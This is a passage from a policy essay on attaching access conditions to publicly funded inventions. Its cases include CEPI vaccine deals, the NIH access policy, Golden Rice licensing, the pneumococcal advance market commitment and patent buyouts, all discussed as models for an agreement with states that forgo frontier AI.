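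Five years later Moderna was in a weaker position. In May 2025 the Trump administration cancelled a contract for its bird flu vaccine, which BNN Bloomberg's *Moderna secures up to US$54.3 million funding for bird flu vaccine* (2025) valued at $700 million. That December CEPI agreed to contribute up to $54.3 million, less than 8 per cent of that value, to the final trial. In return, Moderna promised poorer countries 20 per cent of its manufacturing capacity for the vaccine in an influenza pandemic, at affordable prices, if regulators approve it (CEPI, 2025). The trial was under way by April 2026, according to Gavi's *How a rapid-response bird flu vaccine trial is shaping global preparedness*, but the promise will not be tested unless there is a pandemic.

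The University of Oxford's Covid-19 vaccine is the best evidence that early conditions can work. Before 2020, CEPI had funded the vaccine's underlying technology for use against other diseases, including MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus. Oxford's agreement with CEPI helped shape its licence to AstraZeneca, which promised to give priority to poorer countries and make no profit during the pandemic. CEPI could audit AstraZeneca's cost calculations. By January 2022 the vaccine's makers had supplied 2.5 billion doses, about two-thirds of them to low- and lower-middle-income countries. Oxford deserves much of the credit, since it owned the vaccine and could choose its commercial partner.

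Public Citizen argues that CEPI's conditions were too weak to stop AstraZeneca from prioritizing sales to rich countries. AstraZeneca's no-profit promise did not guarantee equal prices. In January 2021, South Africa agreed to pay AstraZeneca's Indian licensee $5.25 a dose, more than twice what the European Union was paying AstraZeneca. Because the promise lasted only for the pandemic, AstraZeneca began signing contracts at a modest profit in late 2021, although it kept the no-profit price for poorer countries.

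Novavax accepted some of CEPI's strongest terms in return for up to $399 million, part of it an interest-free loan that it would generally repay only from sales. It then promised COVAX 1.1 billion doses. But it did not get its first major approvals until the end of 2021, when other vaccines were plentiful, and its supply contract ended in arbitration and a settlement with Gavi. CEPI's right to a share of production was of little use while Novavax had no approved vaccine to deliver.

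An access clause can also cover the wrong disease. In 2019 the Gates Foundation invested $55 million in BioNTech to support work on HIV and tuberculosis, a year before BioNTech developed its COVID-19 vaccine with Pfizer. In *Linchpin of Gates Foundation's health strategies, 'global access agreements' fail their COVID-19 test*, ImpactAlpha judged the foundation's agreements a failure in the pandemic. AI makes the problem worse, because a model trained with public support for one disease may yield its most valuable drug for another.

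### March-in rights

Governments fund much more research than charities do, but have been slower to enforce access conditions. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, American universities and companies can own the patents on inventions they make with federal money. In return, the funding agency has march-in rights, which let it require the owner to license other firms if, for example, the owner is not bringing the invention into use or meeting health needs.

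No US agency had ever used march-in rights to force a licence when the Commerce Department threatened to use them against Harvard University in August 2025, during a wider political dispute. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had rejected several petitions about expensive drugs. In 2023 it refused to act on the prostate cancer drug Xtandi, partly because it was already widely available, although it cost several times more in the United States than in other rich countries. The law lets the agency decide whether to act, and an agency that wants companies to keep developing its discoveries has reason not to. A state that forgoes frontier AI would need a right that did not depend on the funder's willingness to use it.

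Another part of the Bayh-Dole Act may be more useful. It lets an agency add rights to a funding agreement, including the assignment of foreign patents, when the United States needs them to meet its obligations under a treaty or similar arrangement. If an AI agreement promised licences to states that forgo frontier AI, American agencies could secure the foreign rights in new grants without waiting for Congress to change patent law.

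### The NIH access policy

NIH adopted a narrower access policy in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Trump administration rescinded it in July and issued a new version the same day (Petrie-Flom Center, *Research Funding*, 2025). NIH (2025) described the changes to the text as minor.

The NIH policy took effect on 1 October 2025. A company that wants to license an NIH invention for a medicine, vaccine or device must submit a plan for patient access, which becomes part of the licence. If the company doesn't follow the plan, NIH can charge a higher royalty, end the company's exclusive rights or cancel the licence. Gulvady-Hayes (2026) reported in *Access Granted* that patient advocates had praised the policy and industry had criticized it. Drugs licensed under the policy are unlikely to reach patients for years.

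The policy as written would give little to states that forgo frontier AI. It covers only patents that the US government wholly owns, mainly on the work of NIH's own scientists, and excludes the far larger number of inventions that universities and companies make with NIH grants. Each plan must address access for Americans but can leave out low- and lower-middle-income countries, and the policy does not mention upper-middle-income countries such as Brazil. The company has to take only steps that are "commercially reasonable".

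### Article 9.5 of the Pandemic Agreement

Article 9.5 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement would require each member to adopt a policy on attaching access conditions to publicly funded research on pandemic products and on publishing those conditions. The article's suggested conditions include licences for manufacturers in developing countries, affordable prices and access to technology. *Implementing Article 9.5 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026), a report by the non-profit drug developer DNDi, calls the policy requirement one of the agreement's few binding commitments and urges governments to start implementing it before the agreement takes effect.

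The article's binding part is quite limited. A government must have a policy, but its conditions only "may include" the suggested terms, and each country can adapt its policy to its own circumstances. The duty also concerns access during health emergencies, so it would not cover the kidney tablet. The publication requirement may prove the most valuable, because patients' groups cannot tell whether Novavax or Immunocore kept its promises when the public contracts hide the share of doses and the price limit.

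### Exscientia's promise

Few access clauses in contracts with AI companies are public. The clearest example is the *Global Access Commitments Agreement* (2021) between the Gates Foundation and Exscientia, a British company that designed drugs with AI. The agreement accompanied the foundation's purchase of $35 million of Exscientia shares. Exscientia agreed to spend another $35 million of its own money and to develop up to five antiviral drugs until they were ready for human trials. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, the company kept worldwide rights to the drugs but promised to make them affordable and accessible in developing countries.

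The American AI drug company Recursion bought Exscientia in 2024 and included the agreement in its February 2025 filings, which suggests the commitments survived the sale. None of the antivirals is on the market, so nobody has yet had to define "affordable".

### A model clause for publicly supported AI research

A government can attach the same kind of condition when it gives an AI project computing time or data instead of money. The figures below are illustrative:

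> This clause applies to any research programme that receives public computing time, data or money worth more than $1 million in total. It covers every medicine, crop or device that results from the programme, whatever part AI played and whether or not anyone holds a patent. Within 90 days of a covered product's first approval, the recipient shall offer to supply it to every state listed in the annex at no more than the audited cost of production plus 20 per cent. If the recipient cannot deliver a state's full order within twelve months, it shall license a manufacturer of that state's choice, in any country, and give the manufacturer full production instructions, technical help and permission to rely on the trial data. The recipient grants the funder, from today, a licence to make covered products for the listed states and to authorize others to do so. The funder must use this licence at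 a listed state's request if an independent arbitrator finds that the recipient has missed a deadline by six months, become insolvent, or stopped development for reasons other than safety or scientific failure. The recipient shall then provide the same instructions, technical help and permission. The funder's licence remains in force during any dispute. The recipient shall not sell or license a covered product, or promise an AI developer a share of its revenue, unless the other party accepts this clause. The funder shall publish the full agreement, including prices and quantities.

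The annex would list the states that have agreed to forgo frontier AI. Suppose the company that designed the kidney tablet had used $5 million of time on a public supercomputer. The supercomputer's operator would have records of which programme used the machine, so a listed state would not have to prove that AI discovered the molecule. Paragraph 4 removes the discretion that has kept American agencies from using march-in rights, because the state would ask the arbitrator and the funder would have to follow the decision.

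The length of the annex would determine whether companies accepted the clause. On the earlier figures, a promise to one middle-income country costs the company a little under $3 million at the start of the project, so $5 million of computing time would cover one such promise but not two. If the annex included Japan or Britain, the company would probably rent computers from a commercial provider instead, much as Moderna turned to the US government for money. A government is more likely to get broad terms if it offers something the company cannot buy elsewhere, such as access to a whole country's health records.

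## Golden Rice and drought-tolerant maize

Free licences can be in place long before an invention is ready to use. The inventors of Golden Rice, a genetically modified (GM) crop meant to reduce vitamin A deficiency, began licensing it for poor farmers in 2001. The first Filipino farmers planted it in 2022, and a court stopped them two years later. A similar effort to give African farmers better maize has delivered more seed, but much of it contains no donated gene.

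### Two genes and seventy patents

Rice plants make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in the part of the grain that people eat. Children who lack the vitamin can go blind or die of infections they would otherwise survive. Ingo Potrykus, of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich, and Peter Beyer, of the University of Freiburg, found that the grain lacked only two steps of the chemical pathway that makes beta-carotene. They added a daffodil gene for one step and a bacterial gene for the other, which turned the grain yellow.

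Golden Rice relied on many other people's inventions. *The Intellectual and Technical Property Components of pro-Vitamin A Rice (GoldenRiceTM)* (Kryder, Kowalski and Krattiger, 2000) identified about 70 relevant patents. Around 40 applied in the United States and most of the European Union, 21 in Japan, 11 in China, five in India, one in the Philippines, and none in Bangladesh, Thailand or Myanmar.

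Contracts were a separate obstacle. The inventors had used at least fifteen physical components, such as pieces of DNA, many of them received under agreements that limited their use. These agreements bind the laboratory that signed them even if the farmer's country has granted no patent. Kryder and colleagues estimated that clearing all the rights might require negotiations with 12 to 20 organizations.

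The inventors instead made a deal in 2000 with Zeneca, a British company that soon became part of Syngenta. Zeneca took the commercial rights and got the other permissions, free of charge for humanitarian use, from Bayer, Novartis and several more companies. Monsanto made its own royalty-free pledge that August (Bioprocess Online, 2000).

Critics thought the inventors had given away publicly funded research for very little. RAFI, a campaign group now called ETC Group, argued that most of the patents had little to do with the rice. Its own review, which IATP published, found no more than 11 that might complicate the project. Krattiger and Potrykus (2007), in the *Handbook of Best Practices*, agree that few if any applied in developing countries, and maintain that patents did not delay the rice "by a single day". Neither is neutral, since Krattiger led a separate patent review and Potrykus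 co-invented the rice.

In 2005 Syngenta scientists replaced the daffodil gene in Golden Rice with one from maize, which raised the grain's carotenoid content up to 23-fold. The company donated this new version, which a search of patent records could not have provided.

### Free use below an income ceiling

Syngenta licensed the whole bundle of rights back through the inventors to public research institutes. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, IRRI, became the first licensee in 2001. Public programmes in Bangladesh, China, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, South Africa and Vietnam also obtained licences. Krattiger and Potrykus list the main terms:

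- Farmers in developing countries who earn less than $10,000 a year from farming may grow the rice, and nobody may charge extra for the trait.
- Farmers may sell their harvest and replant their own seed.
- Breeders may put the trait only into publicly owned varieties.
- Nobody may export the rice, except to another licensee for humanitarian research and use.
- Nobody may release it in a country that lacks biosafety rules or has not officially reviewed its safety.
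- Syngenta keeps the commercial rights, including those to improvements, but humanitarian users get the improvements on the original terms.

Breeders are also not allowed to combine the Golden Rice trait with another GM trait unless the public sector controls both, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Golden Rice, Part 4* (2019). They could not, for instance, add a company's drought-tolerance gene.

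Potrykus and AstraZeneca, Zeneca's parent company, agreed on the income ceiling (EcoNexus 2003). Because the ceiling depends on the farmer's income, a poor farmer in China or Brazil can qualify, whereas Gilead's lenacapavir licence excludes both countries. Syngenta gave up little revenue under these terms, since it had no plans to sell Golden Rice itself. A company with a profitable crop would probably want tighter limits. The terms don't adjust the ceiling for inflation, although American prices have nearly doubled since 2000.

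The export ban would be a serious drawback for some states that might forgo frontier AI. Thailand and Vietnam are among the world's largest rice exporters, and their farmers often sell to mills that supply both local and foreign buyers. A farmer there could lose customers by growing a variety that the mill had to keep separate from rice for export.

### Breeding, approval and the Philippine courts

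A gene is of little use to farmers until breeders move it into a variety that grows well locally. They cross the modified plant with the local variety, then repeatedly cross the offspring with the local variety. Each cross halves the average share of unwanted genes, so after six crosses about 1.6 per cent remains. This takes several years, and the resulting plants may still perform poorly. The version of Golden Rice that IRRI first chose for release yielded less than ordinary rice in trials, so around 2014 IRRI switched to another version, GR2E, and had to repeat much of the work. Protesters had also destroyed a Philippine trial field in 2013.

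In February 2017, the Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice) applied to run a field trial of GR2E and to have it approved as food. Regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States cleared it as food in 2018. The Philippines approved the field trial in May 2019 and food use that December, and in July 2021 became the first country to allow commercial planting. The process took more than four years, although a standard Philippine evaluation officially takes 35 to 40 working days at each stage.

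PhilRice's *Malusog Rice*, named after the local term for Golden Rice, reports that the institute began supplying seed to research stations and selected farmers in May 2022, initially in seven provinces. The institute used most of the harvest to produce more seed and test consumers' reactions. Officials hoped to reach 500,000 hectares by 2028, according to Mongabay (2023).

In October 2022, MASIPAG, a Filipino network of farmers and scientists, joined Greenpeace and others in asking the Supreme Court for a writ of kalikasan, a remedy for threats to the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The court issued the writ in April 2023 and sent the case to the Court of Appeals to hear the evidence. Greenpeace called this a win for farmers who had long opposed GM crops.

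The Court of Appeals revoked the planting permit in April 2024, partly because of how the field trial in Isabela province had been approved (Ong, 2024). The rules required a local elected official on the committee that assessed the trial's risks, but PhilRice asked to add one only after it had received the trial permit. The court held that this invalidated the trial permit and therefore the planting permit. PhilRice argued that it had corrected the omission at almost the same time as the trial began. The court replied that the requirement gave the public a chance to take part in the decision.

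The court also applied the precautionary principle, citing a lack of full scientific certainty, and halted planting until the government could prove safety and compliance. The ruling at first blocked applications for every GM crop. In August 2024 the court narrowed the ban to Golden Rice and an insect-resistant eggplant, according to the Inquirer. NAST PHL, the country's science academy, objected that the decision "unnecessarily delays" overdue innovations.

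PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court in October 2024, and the court was still reviewing the case in December 2025, according to the Manila Bulletin (2025). PhilRice stopped planting and stored its seed.

Despite the ruling, Philippine regulators approved a second GM rice variety in April 2026, HIZ039, which has extra iron and zinc. PhilRice itself owns it, according to ISAAA's *Philippines Approves Commercial Propagation of High Iron and Zinc Rice* (2026). Breeders plan to combine its traits with those of Golden Rice. The humanitarian licence should allow this because both are under public control. MASIPAG has called for the immediate suspension of HIZ039 too.

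Some supporters are trying to influence the judges. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) describes a workshop in autumn 2026 for members of the judiciary, including representatives of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals. ISAAA, a non-profit that promotes GM crops, organized it with the industry group CropLife Philippines. Judges may well need to understand the science, but a course run by one side of the dispute is unlikely to make opponents trust their rulings.

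### Donated genes for African maize

The African Agricultural Technology Foundation (AATF), a non-profit in Nairobi, obtains technology from companies and licenses it royalty-free to African breeders and seed firms. In 2008 it began Water Efficient Maize for Africa (WEMA) with Monsanto, the international maize and wheat research centre CIMMYT, and public institutes in Kenya, Mozambique, South Africa, Tanzania and Uganda. The Gates Foundation was a main funder. TELA replaced WEMA in 2018 and added Ethiopia and Nigeria.

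Monsanto, which Bayer has since bought, donated two kinds of trait. One, from a bacterial gene called cspB, helps the plant keep working when water is short. The other, known as Bt, makes the plant produce a protein that kills certain caterpillars.

The drought gene has a fairly small effect. In Monsanto's American trials it raised yields by roughly 6 per cent under drought, and the US Department of Agriculture observed in 2011 that conventional breeding had already produced comparable varieties. To measure the gene's effect, researchers have to plant the same hybrid with and without it and withhold irrigation from both. The developers' figure for Nigeria, up to 10 tonnes a hectare, does not isolate that effect, because it is a maximum under good management for hybrids that carry both traits.

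The case for Bt is stronger. At the Manila workshop, the economist Cesar Quicoy presented surveys from four Philippine provinces in which farmers who adopted Bt maize raised their productivity by 30 per cent on average. Their seed cost about twice as much, but they spent less on insecticide. Better farmers may have been quicker to adopt Bt maize, which would exaggerate the effect. Insects can also adapt, and South African stem borers had become resistant to MON 810, Monsanto's first Bt maize, before WEMA began testing it elsewhere.

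Governments and courts have treated the two traits differently:

| Country | Insect resistance | Drought tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Smallholders have been able to buy TELA hybrids since about 2016 | Regulators approved the gene in 2015, but the Supreme Court of Appeal set the approval aside in October 2024 |
| Nigeria | Regulators approved maize with both traits in 2021, and four hybrids were released in early 2024 | The same hybrids carry the drought gene |
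| Kenya | The regulator gave limited approval in 2016, but a court suspended the introduction of GM crops in March 2025 during an appeal | Trials only |
| Tanzania | Trials only, which the government ordered to end in 2018 | Trials only, which ended under the same order |
| Uganda | Trials only, after the president declined to sign a biosafety law | Trials only |

In 2018, South Africa had also refused a commercial Monsanto maize that combined the drought gene with insect resistance and weedkiller tolerance. The regulator found that Monsanto's data did not adequately show the claimed benefits, a problem that more generous licence terms could not have solved.

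WEMA's breeders also produced dozens of drought-tolerant hybrids by conventional methods. These needed no biosafety approval, and Kenyan farmers could buy the first from 2013, while the GM versions were still in trials. For countries that wanted drought-tolerant maize soon, the breeding programme was more useful than the donated gene.

### Dependence, alternatives and the cost of delay

MASIPAG's Kenneth Cagula warned that corporate GM seed would replace traditional varieties and could trap small farmers in debt, according to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026). This objection is weak against Golden Rice and HIZ039, because a public institute is responsible for both, and farmers can save Golden Rice seed and grow it with their usual fertilizer and pesticide. It is stronger against TELA maize. AATF charges no royalty, but seed companies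 sell the hybrids, and farmers have to buy new seed each year because saved hybrid seed yields less.

It is less certain that Filipino farmers would choose Golden Rice. GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops, cites research suggesting that breeders had put the trait into varieties that were losing popularity and that farmers would plant it only if they were paid to. PhilRice says it chose varieties farmers like. Long approvals increase the risk that a modified variety will be unpopular, because farmers may stop growing the original before the modified version is legal.

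Critics also argue that poverty causes poor nutrition and that governments should tackle poverty directly. Vitamin capsules, fortified food and vegetables already reduce vitamin A deficiency without a new crop. But these measures have not reached everyone. PhilRice cites a 2018–2019 survey in which 15.5 per cent of Filipino children under five, about two million, were deficient. Krattiger and Potrykus put spending on supplements at more than $100 million a year, whereas farmers could keep growing Golden Rice at almost no extra cost.

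PhilRice calculates that a cup of cooked Golden Rice could meet 30 to 50 per cent of a young child's average vitamin A requirement, even after two months in storage and losses in cooking. No independent study has yet tested whether eating it improves vitamin A levels in the communities it is meant for.

Supporters' estimates of the cost of delay depend heavily on such assumptions. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Golden Rice* reports that the crop could prevent 40,000 deaths a year in India. That matches the optimistic case in a 2006 study by Alexander Stein and colleagues, whose pessimistic case was about 5,500. In 2014 Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that a decade's delay had cost India 1.4 million years of healthy life. They treated the rice as ready in the early 2000s, before Syngenta had made the improved version and long before IRRI had a variety with acceptable yields.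 Opponents can't be blamed for the years before the rice was ready, though they bear more responsibility for the delay since 2021.

### How crops differ from medicines

Unlike a medicine, a crop can get mixed into the harvest of a neighbour who chose not to grow it. PhilRice says that rice rarely cross-pollinates over more than a few metres, but that some mixing is inevitable because grain drops in fields and villagers share dryers and mills. The top grade of Philippine milled rice may contain at most 3 per cent visibly different grains, so a farmer of white rice could lose money if too many yellow Golden Rice grains got in.

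Consumers also have to accept the crop. ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) reports a survey of 333 Filipino adults in which willingness to eat the rice was most closely linked to reliable information and confidence that shops would stock it. A frontier state could help pay for information and distribution, but campaigning for the crop itself might do more harm than good.

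Breeders may also need permission to use the local variety. Many countries grant plant variety rights, which give the breeder of a new variety control over sales of its seed. TRIPS lets countries refuse patents on plants but requires them to protect plant varieties in some way. The 1991 version of the UPOV Convention, the main treaty on these rights, lets anyone use a protected variety to breed a different one. But a breeder who adds a single gene and keeps nearly everything else the same generally needs the original breeder's consent to sell the result. Patents can be stricter because few patent laws exempt breeding. A WIPO presentation names only Germany and France as having such an exemption.

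A licence to a drought gene might therefore not let a forgoing state sell the gene in the rice its farmers prefer. Golden Rice avoids this problem by using public varieties. Variety rights can also limit seed saving, though UPOV lets governments make an exception for farmers who replant their own harvest. A separate treaty on plant genetic resources recognizes farmers' rights but leaves national governments to implement them, as SEARICE's *Going Against the Golden Grain* explains.

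Seed saving also affects how an AI agreement could be enforced. Once farmers have a rice variety that breeds true, a frontier state can't easily take it back, even if the forgoing state resumes work on frontier AI. The supplier of a hybrid has more power because it can withhold the parent lines and leave farmers without new seed the following year. The forgoing state should ask for varieties that farmers can replant, or for the parent lines of any hybrid. The frontier state may prefer to keep the parent lines, but cutting off seed would hurt farmers much as suspending a drug licence would hurt patients.

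For either kind of crop, the forgoing state should also ask for the full safety data, money for local trials and help for its own breeders. Even with these, it could not promise that its regulators, courts and public would accept the crop. If they rejected a GM crop, the frontier state might claim to have met its obligations. The agreement should therefore not treat rejection as a breach, and should let the forgoing state choose another product of similar value, such as a conventionally bred variety.

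## Paying for inventions: advance purchase commitments, patent buyouts and the Health Impact Fund

Syngenta could give Golden Rice away because the company had no plans to sell it. A company that must earn back its research costs will usually avoid products for poor buyers, and an AI agreement that promised cheap licences to many states could discourage it further. Economists have proposed several ways to pay inventors separately from the product's price, so that patients pay little more than the cost of production.

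### Why companies underinvest

Suppose a vaccine factory costs $300 million and will make 100 million doses over its life. Materials and labour add $1 a dose, so the full cost is $4 a dose. Poorer countries would pay up to $5. But once the factory exists, the company would rather sell at $2 than leave it idle, and the buyers know this. If the two sides split the difference between $1 and $5, the price is $3 and the company loses $100 million, so a company that foresees this will not build the factory.

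Political pressure to cut a vaccine's price starts as soon as the vaccine exists. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) explains that it discourages research as well as factory building. Poor countries' small budgets also discourage investment, as do people who skip vaccination because their neighbours' vaccinations already protect them.

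An advance market commitment sets the payment before a company invests. Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed the idea in 2004 for diseases such as malaria. Donors would promise to top up the price of any new vaccine that met a set standard, and the company would have to keep its price close to production cost.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

Donors first tried an advance purchase commitment with vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007 Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. The vaccine alliance Gavi launched the scheme in 2009 for 73 poorer countries.

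Gavi's *How it works* sets out the terms. Companies offered to supply part of an expected 200 million doses a year for ten years. A company that promised a quarter of the doses would get a quarter of the $1.5 billion, paid as an extra $3.50 a dose on roughly the first fifth of its deliveries. Apart from this subsidy, it could charge at most $3.50 a dose. Gavi paid most of that price and the recipient country paid the rest, about $0.20 a dose in the poorest countries.

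The British company GSK signed one of the first two contracts in March 2010. The quantities come from Gavi's *1st supply agreements*, and the totals follow from the terms:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Doses promised | 30 million a year for ten years, or 300 million |
| Share of the 200 million target | 15 per cent |
| Share of the $1.5 billion | $225 million |
| Doses that earn the extra $3.50 | About 64 million |
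| Ordinary payments at $3.50 a dose | $1,050 million |
| Total revenue | $1,275 million, or $4.25 a dose |

GSK cut its price to $3.05 in 2017, so it will earn somewhat less than this. At 30 million doses a year, it would collect the whole subsidy in a little over two years, and getting the money that early helps pay for a factory.

Kremer and colleagues show that a company has more reason to build a large factory if its share of the fund depends on how much it commits to supply. If donors had instead paid $3.50 extra on every dose until the money ran out, a company without competitors could have built a small factory and collected the full $1.5 billion slowly.

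Companies still bore much of the risk that countries would not order the vaccine. Gavi normally guaranteed purchases of only 20 per cent in the first year of a contract, 15 per cent in the second and 10 per cent in the third. In 2013 it guaranteed 80 per cent of Pfizer's contracted doses until 2015, and Pfizer lowered its price from $3.50 to $3.30 on all its remaining doses. A frontier state confident of demand could offer a similar guarantee to get a lower price.

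### Results and criticism

Supply of the pneumococcal vaccine to the 73 countries rose from 3 million doses in 2010 to 150 million in 2017, according to the final evaluation, Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021). By 2018 nearly half of the children in these countries were getting the vaccine, a higher share than in the world as a whole. Kremer and colleagues estimate the number of lives saved at 700,000.

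Not all of these lives can be credited to the commitment, because Gavi had already decided in 2006 to offer the vaccine. To estimate the commitment's effect, Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought in the same period without an advance commitment. Coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the slower pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received it, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

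If the commitment caused the whole difference, its $1.3 billion subsidy bought each year of healthy life for about $110, not counting the cost of the extra doses. If it caused only a fifth, the figure is about $550, which is still good value by the usual standards of global health. But a comparison with only one other vaccine is weak evidence, and all three economists had helped to design the scheme. In *Unjournal Evals*, outside reviewers called for more checks on the estimates.

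Gavi's independent final evaluation, which used three comparison vaccines, also found that countries had introduced the pneumococcal vaccine faster, but it was more cautious about the reason. GSK and Pfizer had invested about $500 million in extra capacity, but had planned at least part of this before the commitment began. Few of the national officials who chose the vaccine knew much about the scheme.

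The most common criticism of the commitment is that the vaccine largely existed already. American children had been getting one since 2000, and poor countries lacked it because of its price, as MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) points out. That vaccine did not cover all the strains common in poor countries, but two vaccines that did were in advanced development when donors chose the target, according to Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation*. The final evaluation found no evidence that the commitment had accelerated research on new vaccines. The commitment did encourage companies to develop four-dose vials, which lowered costs and helped increase supply.

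The commitment did not prevent shortages either. MSF reports that supply fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. GSK and Pfizer had built enough capacity to fill their contracts but little more.

MSF also argues that the companies were overpaid. They received 82 per cent of the fund, and the scheme did not require them to disclose their costs or teach other manufacturers. The price probably mattered more than the subsidy. GSK and Pfizer contracted to supply 1.65 billion doses, so each extra dollar per dose would cost $1.65 billion, more than the entire fund.

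Kremer and colleagues reply that donors had to pay enough to persuade the companies to take part, which may be well above the cost of production. A company might fear, for instance, that richer countries would demand the same low price it charged in Africa. The economists compare the $3.50 price with a price of $2. If Gavi could have used the savings to buy a year of healthy life for $1,638, $3.50 was the better choice as long as the lower price carried at least a 1.5 per cent risk that the companies would refuse. If the savings could buy a year of healthy life for $150, the risk would have to exceed 25 per cent.

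The second figure is probably closer to Gavi's real choice, since the pneumococcal vaccine itself cost $83 per year of healthy life gained at the scheme's initial prices. The economists also concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, because both continued to supply the vaccine after their prices fell. MSF's criticism therefore looks justified, although donors could not have known in 2009 the lowest price the companies would accept.

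Competition eventually showed that a much lower price was possible. In June 2020, five years later than planners had expected, the Serum Institute of India agreed to supply the vaccine for $2 a dose. Gavi had held back part of the subsidy to attract new suppliers, and the Serum Institute got $75 million of it. Usher's *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* (2020) reported that donors moved the remaining money to a COVID-19 fund two days after the Serum Institute signed. The supply contracts run until 2029, but countries still have to fund their share of the price, and Stop Pneumonia's *SECURE PCV* (2026) warns that pressure on vaccine budgets is growing.

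### Promising to buy something nobody has invented

The pneumococcal vaccine was easy to specify because doctors knew which strains killed children in Africa and Asia, and companies were already testing vaccines against them. Donors committing to buy a malaria vaccine in 2004 would have had to specify how much protection it must give, for how long and after how many doses, before anyone knew what was possible. If they had insisted on 80 per cent protection and the best vaccine achieved 70, they would have paid nothing for a product that could save many lives, but with looser terms they might have had to pay for a poor vaccine.

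The co-payment gives donors some protection, because a country that must pay a small part of the price will order only a vaccine it wants, and donors owe nothing for vaccines that no country orders. Kremer and colleagues give the example of a malaria vaccine that arrives after genetic engineering has wiped out the mosquitoes that carry the disease. The vaccine might meet every technical requirement, but no country would order it.

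Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) argue in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* that the design should also depend on the product's stage of development. For a vaccine in late trials, the main task is to get companies to build enough capacity. For one that exists only as an idea, the payment has to make it worthwhile for companies to spend years on research that will probably fail. Donors may then do better to promise most of the money to the first successful company, since reserving some for later competitors weakens the incentive to start the research. But they would have to rely on the price cap, instead of competition, to keep the vaccine affordable.

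Politicians have little reason to back commitments for products that are many years away, because any success will come after they leave office. Companies with nearly finished products, meanwhile, will lobby for commitments that suit them. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching several commitments together, some for products close to market and some for distant ones. An AI agreement could do the same, but it would cover only the needs its negotiators had thought of, and some of AI's most valuable discoveries may fall outside them.

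### France buys the daguerreotype

In a patent buyout, a government or fund buys the patent on an existing invention and lets any manufacturer make it. The buyer doesn't have to describe the invention in advance, but must decide what it is worth. *Patent Buyouts* (Kremer, 1998) takes its main historical example from early photography.

By 1837, Louis Daguerre had developed a way to fix images on metal plates. He offered the instructions to a single buyer for 200,000 francs, or to a few hundred subscribers for 1,000 francs each, but found no buyers. The scientist and politician François Arago then persuaded the French government to buy the process in 1839. Daguerre received a pension of 6,000 francs a year and his partner 4,000, and their widows were to receive half. Within months Daguerre's manual had appeared in a dozen languages, and other inventors soon improved his lenses and chemistry.

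Kremer describes France's purchase of Daguerre's photographic process as the purchase of a patent. But according to PCCA, an online archive of writing on photography, Arago and Daguerre thought a patent would be hard to defend because the materials were so common. France was therefore paying largely for know-how. The deal also left out England, a rich market where Daguerre kept a patent.

A buyout can lead people to choose a worse technology because it is free, and this may have happened with the daguerreotype. William Fox Talbot charged high fees for his rival process, and it lost out to the daguerreotype even though his method of printing from negatives was closer to the one that photographers adopted twenty years later.

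In Kremer's other example, South Carolina agreed in 1802 to pay Eli Whitney $50,000 for the rights to his cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seed. The next year it stopped paying, sued to recover what it had paid and had him arrested, before a new legislature reversed the decision in 1804. Once Whitney had shown people how to build the machine, the state had little reason to keep paying him. A frontier state that promised to pay companies over many years would need to reassure them that it would keep paying. The pneumococcal donors did this by having the World Bank record their pledges on its own balance sheet.

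### Kremer's auction

To find a fair price, Kremer proposed an auction:

1. The owner of a patent, ideally on a drug that regulators have approved, asks the government to hold an auction and pays for running it.
2. Other companies submit sealed bids.
3. The government uses the third-highest bid as a guide to what the patent is worth to a private owner. It offers the owner that amount times a fixed markup.
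4. If the owner accepts, a random draw follows. In most cases the government opens the invention to everyone. In a few, it sells the patent to the highest bidder at the price of the second-highest bid.

The government occasionally sells a patent so that bidders have a reason to bid what they think it is worth. If it never sold one, they could name any figure at no risk. The markup is there because an invention is usually worth more to society than to its owner. Kremer estimated that original research might return more than three times as much to society as to the company that paid for it, but used a markup of two to be cautious.

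In an earlier example, the owner of the kidney tablet earned $57 million a year from one middle-income country. Ten years of that profit is worth about $350 million today at a discount rate of 10 per cent. Suppose rivals bid $360 million, $350 million, $340 million and $300 million for the country's patent. The government offers the owner twice the third-highest bid, or $680 million, and the owner accepts. If the government sells one patent in ten to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid, $350 million, its average cost is $645 million per patent.

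That is nearly twice the owner's lost profit. The markup makes sense for a government that wants to encourage research, but a frontier state that only wanted to supply one country would be tempted to drop it.

Without a markup, the auction can fail because the owner knows more than the bidders. Suppose the owner knows the patent's true value, but rivals know only that every value between $200 million and $600 million is equally likely. If a rival bids the average of $400 million, the owner will sell only if the patent is worth less than that, and such patents are worth $300 million on average. Rivals therefore bid less, more owners refuse to sell, and bids fall towards $200 million.

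Under Kremer's formula, a larger markup persuades more owners to sell. With a 20 per cent markup, bids settle at $250 million and the government offers $300 million, so only the owners of the least valuable quarter of patents sell. With a 50 per cent markup, rivals bid $400 million, the government offers $600 million and every owner sells. In practice, owners' information advantage over bidders may be smaller, because trials will have revealed a good deal about an approved drug.

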